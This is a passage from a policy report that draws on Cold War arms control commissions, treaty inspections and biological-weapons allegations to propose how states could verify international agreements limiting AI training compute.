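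Both descriptions could be true, since a roof blocks a satellite's view whatever the reason for building it. In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half while insisting that it had always complied. The Soviet Union said that the smaller shelters still impeded verification, and it complained again in the SALT II talks in November 1978, arguing that they made it harder to tell single-warhead and multiple-warhead Minutemen apart. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979. The two sides then agreed in SALT II not to cover missile silos with shelters that impeded verification. Graybeal considered this the only Soviet complaint of the period with real substance.

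The State Department also reported several smaller disputes:

| Accuser | Concern | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A new missile-defence radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula in 1975, outside the test ranges that the United States had listed | The area was already a test range in 1972 | The sides agreed that it was a test range and clarified how to establish new ones |
| United States | A large net over a test silo in 1977 | The concealment rule did not apply | The Soviet Union removed the net |
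| Soviet Union | Incomplete dismantling of a missile-defence radar site in Montana | Photographs of the site before and after | Apparently settled |
| Soviet Union | New American radars that might support a nationwide missile defence, raised in 1978 | The radars were for early warning; the United States supplied technical details | The Soviet side took note |

In these cases the accused government usually supplied information or changed its conduct without admitting a breach, which made compromise easier but left the historical record ambiguous. The State Department also had an interest in showing that disputes had been settled in Geneva, because it published its report while the Carter administration was asking the Senate to approve SALT II. But the outcomes are fairly concrete, since American intelligence could see, for example, whether a net had been removed.

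Complaints from one side also prompted complaints from the other. Buchheim said compliance took up only a small part of the commission's time, and that the Soviet side insisted on raising about as many topics as the Americans did. Graybeal thought the Soviets had brought up some old American missile launchers partly to balance the number of complaints. Any state that makes an allegation under an AI agreement should expect one in return.

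### Whether privacy buried violations

Buchheim and Graybeal both credited privacy with much of the commission's success. Officials could discuss an odd finding before outsiders concluded that the other side was cheating and the agreement was collapsing. Buchheim said that Soviet officials would tolerate even the word "cheating" in a closed room, but minded the United States "forever going around the world calling them liars and cheats".

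Critics answered that private meetings also made it easy to hide violations. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, wrote in Reader's Digest that the Soviet Union had repeatedly and flagrantly broken its agreements. Graybeal thought Laird had exaggerated considerably, but much of the evidence that could have settled the argument was secret. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that the public was more likely to believe a specific charge than a general assurance that the commission had dealt with everything.

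Senator John Glenn worried that a president who had spent months persuading the country to accept a treaty would be reluctant to announce soon afterwards that the other side was violating it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unanswered suspicion would damage the agreement more than an early question. His advice is sound, but he assumes that a president looks beyond the next few months. Six congressional committees received any understandings that the commission reached, but not the minutes of the meetings at which officials discussed which concerns to raise. Congress could therefore learn more easily what the commission had settled than which concerns the administration had decided not to raise.

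According to Graybeal, the negotiating record made clear that the privacy rule did not prevent the American government from publishing if it decided that this was in the national interest. The United States released a report on compliance in February 1978. Soviet officials protested the next month, but the commission went on meeting, and by July 1979 the Soviet side had not formally raised the point again. A consultative body therefore seems able to keep working after a party publishes an account of concluded discussions. Graybeal favoured keeping discussions private while they were under way, then reconsidering whether to publish the result.

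### The decline under Reagan

Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes a commission that was active under Carter but that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed between 1981 and 1985, while public charges of Soviet cheating made useful talks harder. Everard attributes the change partly to the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for higher defence spending and against SALT II. By the end of 1979 its leaders had taken part in 479 broadcasts, press conferences and other events. Reagan was a member, and many of its directors joined his administration. Everard is openly hostile to the committee, so the account of its motives needs some caution.

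The CIA's declassified *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) was part of the preparation for the commission's 29th session, in October 1985. Its covering memorandum called the executive branch "once again highly fractured" over what to do there, as it had been for several years. The agencies could not agree on whether to pursue seven of the subjects at all, but they did agree to pursue several others, including a large radar at Krasnoyarsk and the SS-25 missile. The Soviet side had its own list, including Reagan's plans for missile defence.

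One internal argument was about old bombers. The Soviet Union said that it had converted some of its Bison bombers into tanker aircraft, which would not count towards the SALT II limit. American intelligence accepted this for a few but judged that as many as 30 were still bombers. Meanwhile, Soviet officials wanted the commission to approve another way of dismantling missile launchers on submarines. The State Department proposed that the United States accept the submarine procedure in return for strict rules on bombers, which could force the Soviet Union to scrap the disputed Bisons or an equal number of other weapons.

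The Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly opposed this. They argued that the Soviet Union already had to get under the limit and should receive nothing for doing so. They also feared that the new procedure would make it easier to turn old missile submarines into cruise-missile carriers, and would imply that the United States accepted Soviet violations. The arms control agency wanted to postpone the question, while the American commissioner favoured taking it up.

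The Defense Department reasonably worried that a state that earns concessions by ending a violation may be tempted to start another. But the commission could not order the Soviet Union to scrap anything, so refusing every trade left the United States little to do there except repeat the charge. A trade is easier to defend when the accused also gives up something the rules had not clearly required. The State Department's proposal partly met that test, because no agreed rules for dismantling bombers were in force.

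*SCC*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the commission could succeed only when the leaders of both countries wanted solutions that suited both. The commission's history largely supports this, because its rules were the same in 1985 as in 1975 but its results were much worse. However, the disputes had also become harder. Removing a net was easy for the Soviet Union, while giving up a new missile or a giant radar meant abandoning years of investment. Even with willing leaders, the commission of 1975 might well have failed to settle the disputes of 1985.

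### The red paint on the RS-24

The commissions of START and the INF Treaty kept the same basic design. However, START's text called for the parties to "resolve" compliance questions, whereas Article XIII of the older treaty had called for them only to "consider" such questions.

The case of Russia's RS-24 missile shows what resolving a question could mean. START assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, which a party could not later raise. Russia had declared its Topol-M missile with one warhead. The RS-24, which Russia first tested in 2007, looked very similar but carried several. The extra warheads were unlawful if the RS-24 was a modified Topol-M, but if it was a new type, Russia could deploy it with a separate warhead count. Painting a section of the launch canister red made it acceptable to deploy the RS-24 as a new type.

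One can see this as ignoring a possible violation. Paint does not change what a missile can carry, and the rule was meant to stop a party from cheaply adding warheads to missiles it already had. If the RS-24 was essentially a Topol-M with more warheads, Russia had broken the rule.

The case for calling it problem-solving is somewhat better. START counted warheads by missile type, so each side had to be able to tell the types apart, and a visible mark can help. If observers can recognise an RS-24, they can count it with all its warheads. Russia was also far below START's ceiling of 6,000 warheads, so a generous reading did little harm, though it would have been much harder to justify if Russia had been close to the ceiling.

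A similar compromise could be useful for AI if it restored the ability to measure what the agreement limits. Suppose a data centre's operator says that a group of chips is answering customers' questions, but a rival suspects they are training a model. If the operator agreed to put those chips on a separate network and meter the traffic between them, the rival could check the claim without anyone admitting anything. An agreement between the two governments merely to call the work "maintenance" would end the argument without reducing the risk.

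### Proposals for the United States and China

The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September has no consultative body. Three proposals from 2026 suggest how the two governments could discuss AI risks more regularly.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. The body would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and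 both governments benefit.

The maritime meetings were also vulnerable to political disputes. China cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A body that stops meeting whenever relations worsen will be unavailable when allegations are most likely. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, prefer civilian hosts because they consider military channels especially exposed to political shocks. They also want the channel used regularly between emergencies. But they would limit it to voluntary exchanges of technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions or theft by criminals, and leave hostile acts by states to other forums. A government could use the channel to report an accident but would have to raise a compliance allegation elsewhere.

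In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose an even more modest arrangement, in which technical experts from both governments would regularly compare how they test models and how they reduce a short list of risks, including cyberattacks and help with making weapons. Neither government would do anything in exchange for a promise from the other. The talks would exclude export controls, and would turn to red lines only after the two countries had built some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander reject the comparison with arms control because they think bargaining would overload a dialogue that has barely begun.

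This advice suits the present, when there are no limits to enforce. The Standing Consultative Commission also began with technical work, and its members knew each other before they had to discuss accusations. But they had a binding text from the start and could judge each other's conduct against it. An exchange of best practices creates no commitments, so it cannot establish whether a state has complied. If Washington and Beijing later agree on a training limit, the technical exchange could supply experienced people and tested definitions, but a separate body would still have to hear allegations.

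### Technical staff or diplomats

The first official American-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because of who attended. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults both delegations, noting that White House and State Department officials led the American one and that neither side sent an institution with both technical ability and authority over advanced models.

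By July 2026 the United States and China had partly reversed positions. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in the next talks and that China wanted technical engagement rather than political talks.

An AI commission needs both specialists and people with political authority, as the commission in Geneva had. A specialist can recognise an evasive answer about chip use, but only someone with political authority can promise that a practice will stop. Both should stay in their posts for years. Graybeal served as commissioner for more than three years. By contrast, in April 2026 the White House removed a new head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main government office for testing advanced models, after four days, according to the Asia Society.

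The staff should ask questions that evidence can answer, such as how many chips ran and for how long. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by computer "with the intent of" helping their companies. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, the promise proved unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

### Sessions, deadlines and publicity

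Two sessions a year would be far too few for an AI commission. The commission's eighth session opened in March 1976, five months after the seventh had closed. In that time, a thousand H100 chips could complete five training runs of 10^24 FLOP, one after another. An AI commission could meet every month, by video if necessary, and let either side call an urgent meeting within two or three days. The monthly meetings would be useful even when there was little to discuss, because requesting a special session is itself a political signal, while a question on a routine agenda attracts less attention.

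The consultative body would also need deadlines, which the 1973 regulations lacked. One schedule could require the accused party to acknowledge a question within 24 hours and order the operator to preserve its records on the same day. A first factual answer would be due within a week, and the supporting records a week after that. Even this schedule would take almost half of the 29 days that a thousand chips need to reach 10^24 FLOP. For a larger cluster, the parties would have to shorten the schedule or agree in advance to pause suspicious work.

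A deadline cannot make a government answer, but it can make silence easier to interpret. Elmgren and Koh point out that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The two countries' defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Without a deadline, an accused government can say for months that it is still looking into the matter. Missing a deadline is a small but clear breach, and the agreement could let the other side respond by requesting an inspection.

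The parties could adopt a publicity rule close to the one Graybeal preferred. Questions and answers would stay private for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days. Each side would then publish a short statement of what it had asked, what answer it had received and whether it considered the matter closed, leaving out trade secrets and intelligence sources. Either side could ask for one extension. The prospect of publication would give the accused a reason to answer properly and discourage the accuser from making charges that would look unfounded by the time they were published. To address Glenn's worry, each government could also show a small group of its own legislators the concerns it had decided not to raise.

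### The companies that hold the facts

When the Soviet Union asked about the Minuteman shelters, the US Air Force owned the silos, and the president could order changes to them. The answers to most questions about a training run would be in a private company's logs, which the US government might not have. CAISI tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but the Asia Society notes that these arrangements are voluntary and that CAISI cannot control a model's release. In China, the Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments of models before deployment, but the Asia Society finds that China also lacks a body with clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced models.

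If companies sat on the commission as members, they would bring commercial interests as well as facts. A company might want to answer as little as possible, or to learn something about a foreign competitor. It would be safer for governments to be the only members and to bring company engineers as advisers. The 1973 regulations already allowed commissioners to invite whatever experts they needed. An engineer could explain a log to the other side's specialists, then leave before the governments discussed what to do.

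Each state would first need a domestic law requiring its companies to preserve records and answer the government's questions within the treaty's deadlines. Otherwise, a government might truthfully reply that it did not know and had no power to find out. A company could answer in a signed technical statement, with domestic penalties for a false one. The government would pass the statement on and remain responsible for it, so it could not later blame the company for misleading the other side.

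Rented computing needs its own rule, because a developer in one country may train a model on chips in another. The state hosting the chips could answer for their use, and the developer's state could answer for the model. If the chips are in a country outside the agreement, the developer's state should have to produce the rental records, since the commission would have no one else to ask.

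## Inspecting a suspected site without exposing its secrets

When an accused government's answers and records do not settle a question, the other side may ask to see the site. In a routine inspection, inspectors visit a site the host has declared, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. A challenge inspection is a response to a suspicion and may take them to an undeclared site. American and Soviet (later Russian) teams carried out more than a thousand inspections of declared sites under nuclear treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members an unusually broad right to request challenge inspections, but no member has ever used it.

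### A short-notice inspection under the INF Treaty

For a short-notice inspection under the INF Treaty, the inspecting side announced at least 16 hours ahead when its team would land and who was on it, but not which site it wanted to inspect. The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required the team to wait at least four hours after landing before naming the site. The host then had nine hours to take the team there, so the people at the site had little time to prepare. At the airport, escorts examined the team's equipment to make sure it could not be used for anything but the inspection.

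A team had at most ten inspectors. On arrival they received a briefing of up to an hour, a count of the missiles and launchers present, and a diagram showing where each was. They could post inspectors at the exits, and no vehicle big enough to carry a missile could leave until they had checked it. The inspection lasted up to 24 hours, or 32 if the escorts agreed.

The inspectors could look inside a building or container only if it was large enough to hold an item that the treaty covered. If it was smaller, they could only measure it and look at the outside. Only the escorts could take photographs. They used the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. One person from each side signed every measurement.

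If something puzzled the inspectors, they asked the escorts to explain it during the visit. If the explanation did not satisfy them, the host had to photograph the object or building. The question, the answer and the photographs then went into a report, which both sides completed and signed within four hours of the inspection's end. The host could add written comments. The inspectors did not rule on compliance. An American inspection official explained in a National Academies Press volume that inspectors recorded their findings and sent them to Washington, where others judged compliance.

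In the treaty's first two months, American teams had to visit 133 Soviet sites to check the declared inventory. Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and each used all 60. Counting visits to watch missiles being destroyed, American teams made more than 400 inspections in those years and Soviet teams more than 230, according to an official history published by the Federation of American Scientists. About 30 American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

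Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a modern Soviet missile that the treaty did not limit. According to The Moscow Times (2012), both travelled on trucks in sealed canisters, and American inspectors had to be sure that an SS-25 canister did not hold an SS-20. Inspectors had the same worry at bases where SS-25s had replaced SS-20s. Opening every canister would have exposed the SS-25 to them.

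The solution was to measure neutrons, because the SS-20's three warheads gave off a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team measured both types in the summer of 1989 to set a benchmark. From then on, inspectors measured the canisters from outside while their escorts watched, and both sides recorded the readings. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark. Otherwise the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened as a check on the method.

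### What the United States lost when inspections stopped

The INF Treaty gave no right to search undeclared sites. START had 12 types of inspection, but its "suspect-site" inspections covered only facilities on an agreed list, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. Each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find weapons hidden elsewhere.

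New START reduced the number of short-notice inspections from 28 a year to 18, though one inspection could now cover what had previously taken two, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* reports that the United States and Russia had carried out 294 inspections by early 2019. They suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia then obstructed efforts to resume them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*.

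The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows the consequences of going without inspections. For 2024, the department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, but it thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. When inspections were still taking place, the host declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and visiting inspectors chose one missile to check, up to ten times a year. The department conceded that renewed inspections and data exchanges would not have removed all uncertainty. Still, the case gives a fair measure of what inspections add, because without them the United States could rule out a large violation but not a small one.

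### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member may ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect any place on another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope.

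The host receives at least 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival. It can propose a different perimeter from the one the accuser requested, and the two sides may negotiate for up to three days. During that time the host must record the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors can monitor the exits. The host must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their landing. They then have up to 84 hours to inspect, unless both sides agree to more.

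Inside the site, the host may use managed access, which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random rather than enter all of them. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in some other way. British officials helped develop these techniques by staging practice inspections at their own military sites in the late 1980s.

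The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe used a weaker version. One party could ask to inspect an area of up to 65 square kilometres, but the host could refuse if it gave reasonable assurance that the area held no undeclared weapons. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* (1992) also allowed hosts to shroud sensitive objects and required inspectors to get permission to photograph sensitive points.

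### Why no state has requested one

Governments rarely explain why they have not asked for a challenge inspection. The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention without requesting one, so a lack of suspicion cannot be the reason. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) argues that such inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. That may explain some cases, but the accuser also takes risks. Its choice of site can reveal what its spies know, and the accused may request an inspection in return. Softer procedures, such as a written request for clarification, carry less political risk.

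The accuser may also be wrong in public. In 1993, before the convention was in force, the United States alleged that the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials and American advisers searched the ship's containers in a Saudi port and found none. China demanded an apology, which the United States refused to give, and China still resents the episode. Under managed access, inspectors may also find nothing because the host restricted what they saw, and the host will then present the result as proof of innocence.

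An unused right to request inspections may still deter some violations, since a government planning a violation must allow for a visit. But after 29 years without a request, it can reasonably think a visit unlikely. The accuser would at least learn something from a refusal. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal deepened suspicion, but it did not get inspectors into the sites.

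The INF quota worked much better, probably because inspecting a site did not imply an accusation. Each side had a fixed number of inspections, did not have to give a reason for choosing a site, and knew that the other would use its own quota too. An AI agreement could give each party a similar quota for declared data centres and reserve challenge inspections for undeclared ones. A party that suspected a declared site could then check it without making a formal allegation.

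### When access threatens security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states accept so little inspection because the access a rival needs to judge their compliance can also expose weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to judge compliance without exposing more than the inspected state can tolerate. Daley adds that the problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work share a building and outside monitoring cannot show whether a state is complying.

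Inspections can expose a state's secrets. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. Powerful states worry about this risk too. In early 1987 the Reagan administration proposed letting INF inspectors visit almost any suspected site at short notice. It backed away from the proposal later that year, after Soviet leaders showed they might agree, because American agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their facilities.

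Daley argues that in AI these pressures would reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves the other side less certain. Opponents of the agreement on that side use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. Better AI analysis would help detect violations, but it would also let a rival infer more from the same data, perhaps years later. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power.

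To slow this cycle, Daley proposes "filterability". Inspectors should be able to learn whether a party complied without learning related secrets, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. The neutron measurements of 1989 came close. The Americans learned whether a canister held a banned missile, while the Soviet escorts watched every reading and knew what data the Americans took home.

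The inspections that states did accept support Coe and Vaynman's argument more clearly than Daley's. Negotiators limited access by size, time and place, as one would expect if both sides feared exposure. But demands for access did not keep growing. By the time of New START, the United States and Russia had years of experience with each other's forces, and they accepted fewer inspections and gave up permanent monitoring of missile factories. Exposure is also not always harmful. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that START inspectors learned things unrelated to the treaty's limits, and that this openness helped to ease suspicions.

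AI may still be a harder case. The United States and Russia had roughly equal arsenals, and each could survive the other learning a good deal about its weapons. Daley points out that a state expecting a decisive lead in AI would have much more to lose from exposure. The historical cases also come from treaties that both sides signed, so they cannot show how often fear of exposure prevented an agreement.

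### What the Uppsala data add

In April 2026, about 60 researchers and arms control professionals spent two days at Uppsala University in Sweden analysing a database of arms control agreements. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which maintains the database, says it covers 128 agreements. The analyses of inspection use a much smaller part of it, 99 provisions for checking compliance in treaties dated between 1959 and 2015.

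In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other under 58 of 61 provisions. In treaties with more members, states inspected each other under 53 per cent of the provisions, and international bodies inspected them under the rest. International bodies handled only 21 per cent of all provisions, but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that these bodies used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other.

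*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. START scored highest, at 58.7. New START scored 56.8, the INF Treaty 53.7 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. There were many exceptions, which the paper attributes to the politics of each negotiation.

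These results are useful for describing what negotiators usually write, but they are weak evidence about what works. The data cover provisions rather than inspections, so a right to challenge inspections counts whether or not anyone uses it. Many of the 61 bilateral provisions come from a few American-Soviet treaties and copy one another, so they are not independent choices. Thirteen challenge provisions are too few to support a firm conclusion. The teams also differ on whether the 99 provisions come from 31 treaties or 33. The INF Treaty collapsed despite a high score from Wan and colleagues, who chose the weights themselves, for example counting depth of access more heavily than the independence of the inspectors.

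The teams draw somewhat different lessons for AI. Chennery and colleagues would start with each government overseeing its own laboratories under bilateral arrangements, while preparing an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new multilateral body from the start. Its inspectors could visit automatically when monitoring data showed an anomaly, so no state would have to make an accusation. This deals with the main weakness of challenge inspections. But most early alarms may be false, so the body would also need rules for dismissing an alarm after a quick look at the records. Otherwise it would spend much of its time on pointless visits.

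### Three claims about data centres

Counting chips does not show what they are computing, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from declarations and lists the claims a verifier would have to check: that the declared uses are true, that the declared clusters have no large hidden uses, and that there are no large hidden clusters. An accurate declaration could still describe a forbidden run, so the verifier must also compare each declared use with the rules. Because a violator needs only one gap, the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

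**Declared uses are true.** The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with its code and data. A secured computer then repeats some randomly chosen segments of the run to see whether each leads from one saved copy to roughly the next. If a share *f* of the segments is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

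If 5 per cent of segments were false, checking 60 segments would find at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time. In a run of 10,000 equal segments, those checks would need only 0.6 per cent of the run's computation. The 95 per cent figure holds only if a false segment always fails the test, which researchers have not yet established.

To check declared clusters for hidden uses, the verifier could use sensors to record the power that chips draw, and network taps to record a random sample of the data passing between them. Analysts would compare both with the declared work. Power data would show roughly how much computing took place, and network data would show more about what kind it was. Chips could also keep signed records of their own activity. These would give the clearest view, but the verifier would have to trust the chips. Baker and colleagues report that many security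 features in existing chips have failed under attack, and estimate that replacing just 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Satellites can look for buildings that house hidden clusters, and registries can track chips from the factory to the data centre and on to disposal. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements by the problem each policy addresses. They found that the proposals concentrate on monitoring known chips and pay less attention to tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to be the first of these tasks to fail as dangerous models come to need less computation.

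According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They note that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Whether this is good enough depends on the compute limit. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months to reach 10^26 FLOP, which gives intelligence agencies and whistleblowers some time to expose the run. The same chips would reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, in about three days. A ban with a threshold that low would have to depend mainly on tracking chips.

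Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work can test all three claims. Baker and colleagues think these could start with relatively little preparation, whereas violators will probably be able to get around the technical methods until much more research is done. The choice for a particular allegation might look like this:

| Allegation | Main method | Readiness | What else it could reveal | What remains unproved |
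|---|---|---|---|---|
| A declared run differed from its records | Repeat random segments on a secured computer | Research stage | The model, data and code, if the computer leaks | That the tests catch every false record |
| A declared data centre ran a hidden job | Power sensors and network taps | Basic devices exist; jointly vetted devices and reliable analysis do not | Spare capacity, outages, pace of experiments | How large a job could go unnoticed |
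| A hidden data centre exists | Satellites, chip tracking, intelligence | Satellites and intelligence are in use; complete chip tracking is not | The size and location of a country's computing power | That concealed sites would come to light |
| A developer misreported a model's test results | Repeat the test on secured chips | Small pilots, including one by AISI with Anthropic | The model's other abilities, if the test is too broad | That the chips would withstand a hostile state |
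| Any of these | Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready to start | Unrelated projects and the names of staff | How many people would speak truthfully |

Baker and colleagues limit their methods to cases where thousands of advanced chips run for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a run only slightly above the proposed ban's threshold could be too small for these methods. The parties would need either methods that work on smaller runs or a higher threshold.

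### A visit to a data centre

Managed access at a data centre could resemble the neutron measurements. Inspectors would count chips, compare serial numbers with the declared list, and check seals and power meters, none of which would require looking at a screen. A secured computer on the site would hold the sensitive files. The verifier would supply the computer and check it for tampering, while the host would control everything that left the room. The computer might report only that the records matched, that they did not, or that the test was inconclusive. Both sides would have to agree on the test beforehand, as the Americans and Soviets did with the 50 per cent rule.

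Inspections would have to happen much faster than those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors might wait 120 hours after first notice to get inside a site. In that time, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP and be well into another. Even the INF Treaty allowed at least 29 hours between first notice and the latest permitted arrival at the site. Once a run has ended, inspectors may find only records, so logging and metering must begin long before anyone suspects a violation. The visit would then mainly confirm that the records and instruments are genuine.

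The parties would also need inspectors who understand the records. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could briefly borrow engineers from companies, but those engineers would be visiting their employers' competitors. A permanent staff with better pay and a ban on moving straight to a rival company would cost more but cause fewer disputes. Each country could train that staff as the British did, by having one team inspect the country's data centres while another tries to protect the secrets there.

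## Accusations that could not be investigated: Sverdlovsk and yellow rain

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and gives a party no right to visit the laboratories of another party it suspects. *Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes, 2021) explains that remote sensors could not show whether a state had biological weapons and that East and West could not agree on inspections.

In the convention's first decade, the United States made two serious accusations against the Soviet Union. The accusation about anthrax in Sverdlovsk was correct, though scientists doubted it for years. The accusation about "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia is still contested, and most of the physical evidence for it has been discredited.

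### What the convention offered an accuser

Article V commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem with the convention. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence", according to a background paper by the United Nations (2004). This is a difficult requirement to meet, since the best evidence may be inside a laboratory that the accuser cannot enter. The Council may investigate, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto any inquiry into its own conduct.

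In 1986 the parties recognised a right under Article V to call a consultative meeting, and in 1991 they set a 60-day deadline for holding one, according to UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022). Cuba used the procedure in 1997 to accuse the United States of releasing a crop pest over Cuban territory. Each side had 30 minutes to present its case, and 13 governments then sent comments. The final report reached no definite conclusion, citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

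Russia called the second such meeting in 2022, alleging that the United States was funding weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories. When the meeting did not produce the outcome it wanted, Russia lodged the first complaint ever made under Article VI. The Security Council rejected its call for an inquiry by three votes to two, with every non-permanent member abstaining. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, considers the charges manifestly false and notes that many of the documents Russia presented as secret had been on public websites for years. But Russia kept adding new charges, so the accused could never answer them all. A procedure without investigators is therefore also a poor way to clear an innocent state.

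Negotiators worked on a protocol with verification measures from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate less than two hours before that year's review conference was due to close (Rissanen, 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). More recently, Kazakhstan (2024) has proposed an international agency for biological security.

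### Sverdlovsk

In early 1980 Western newspapers reported that anthrax had broken out the previous spring in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. The United States alleged that spores had escaped from a military laboratory there, known as Compound 19. Soviet journals blamed meat from infected animals. This was possible, because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917.

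Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, pressed Soviet officials to let independent scientists investigate. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin, with 64 deaths. Meselson and several colleagues, who had not been able to visit the city, thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence from patients and autopsies.

Doubts grew from 1990, when Sverdlovsk doctors questioned the meat story in the Russian press. In May 1992 a Moscow newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, gave no details, and the chairman of his disarmament committee soon expressed doubt about the claim.

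The best evidence came from Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Local officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they rebuilt the list of victims from gravestones, interviews with survivors and relatives, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and a government list of 68 dead drawn up to compensate families. They ended up with data on 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

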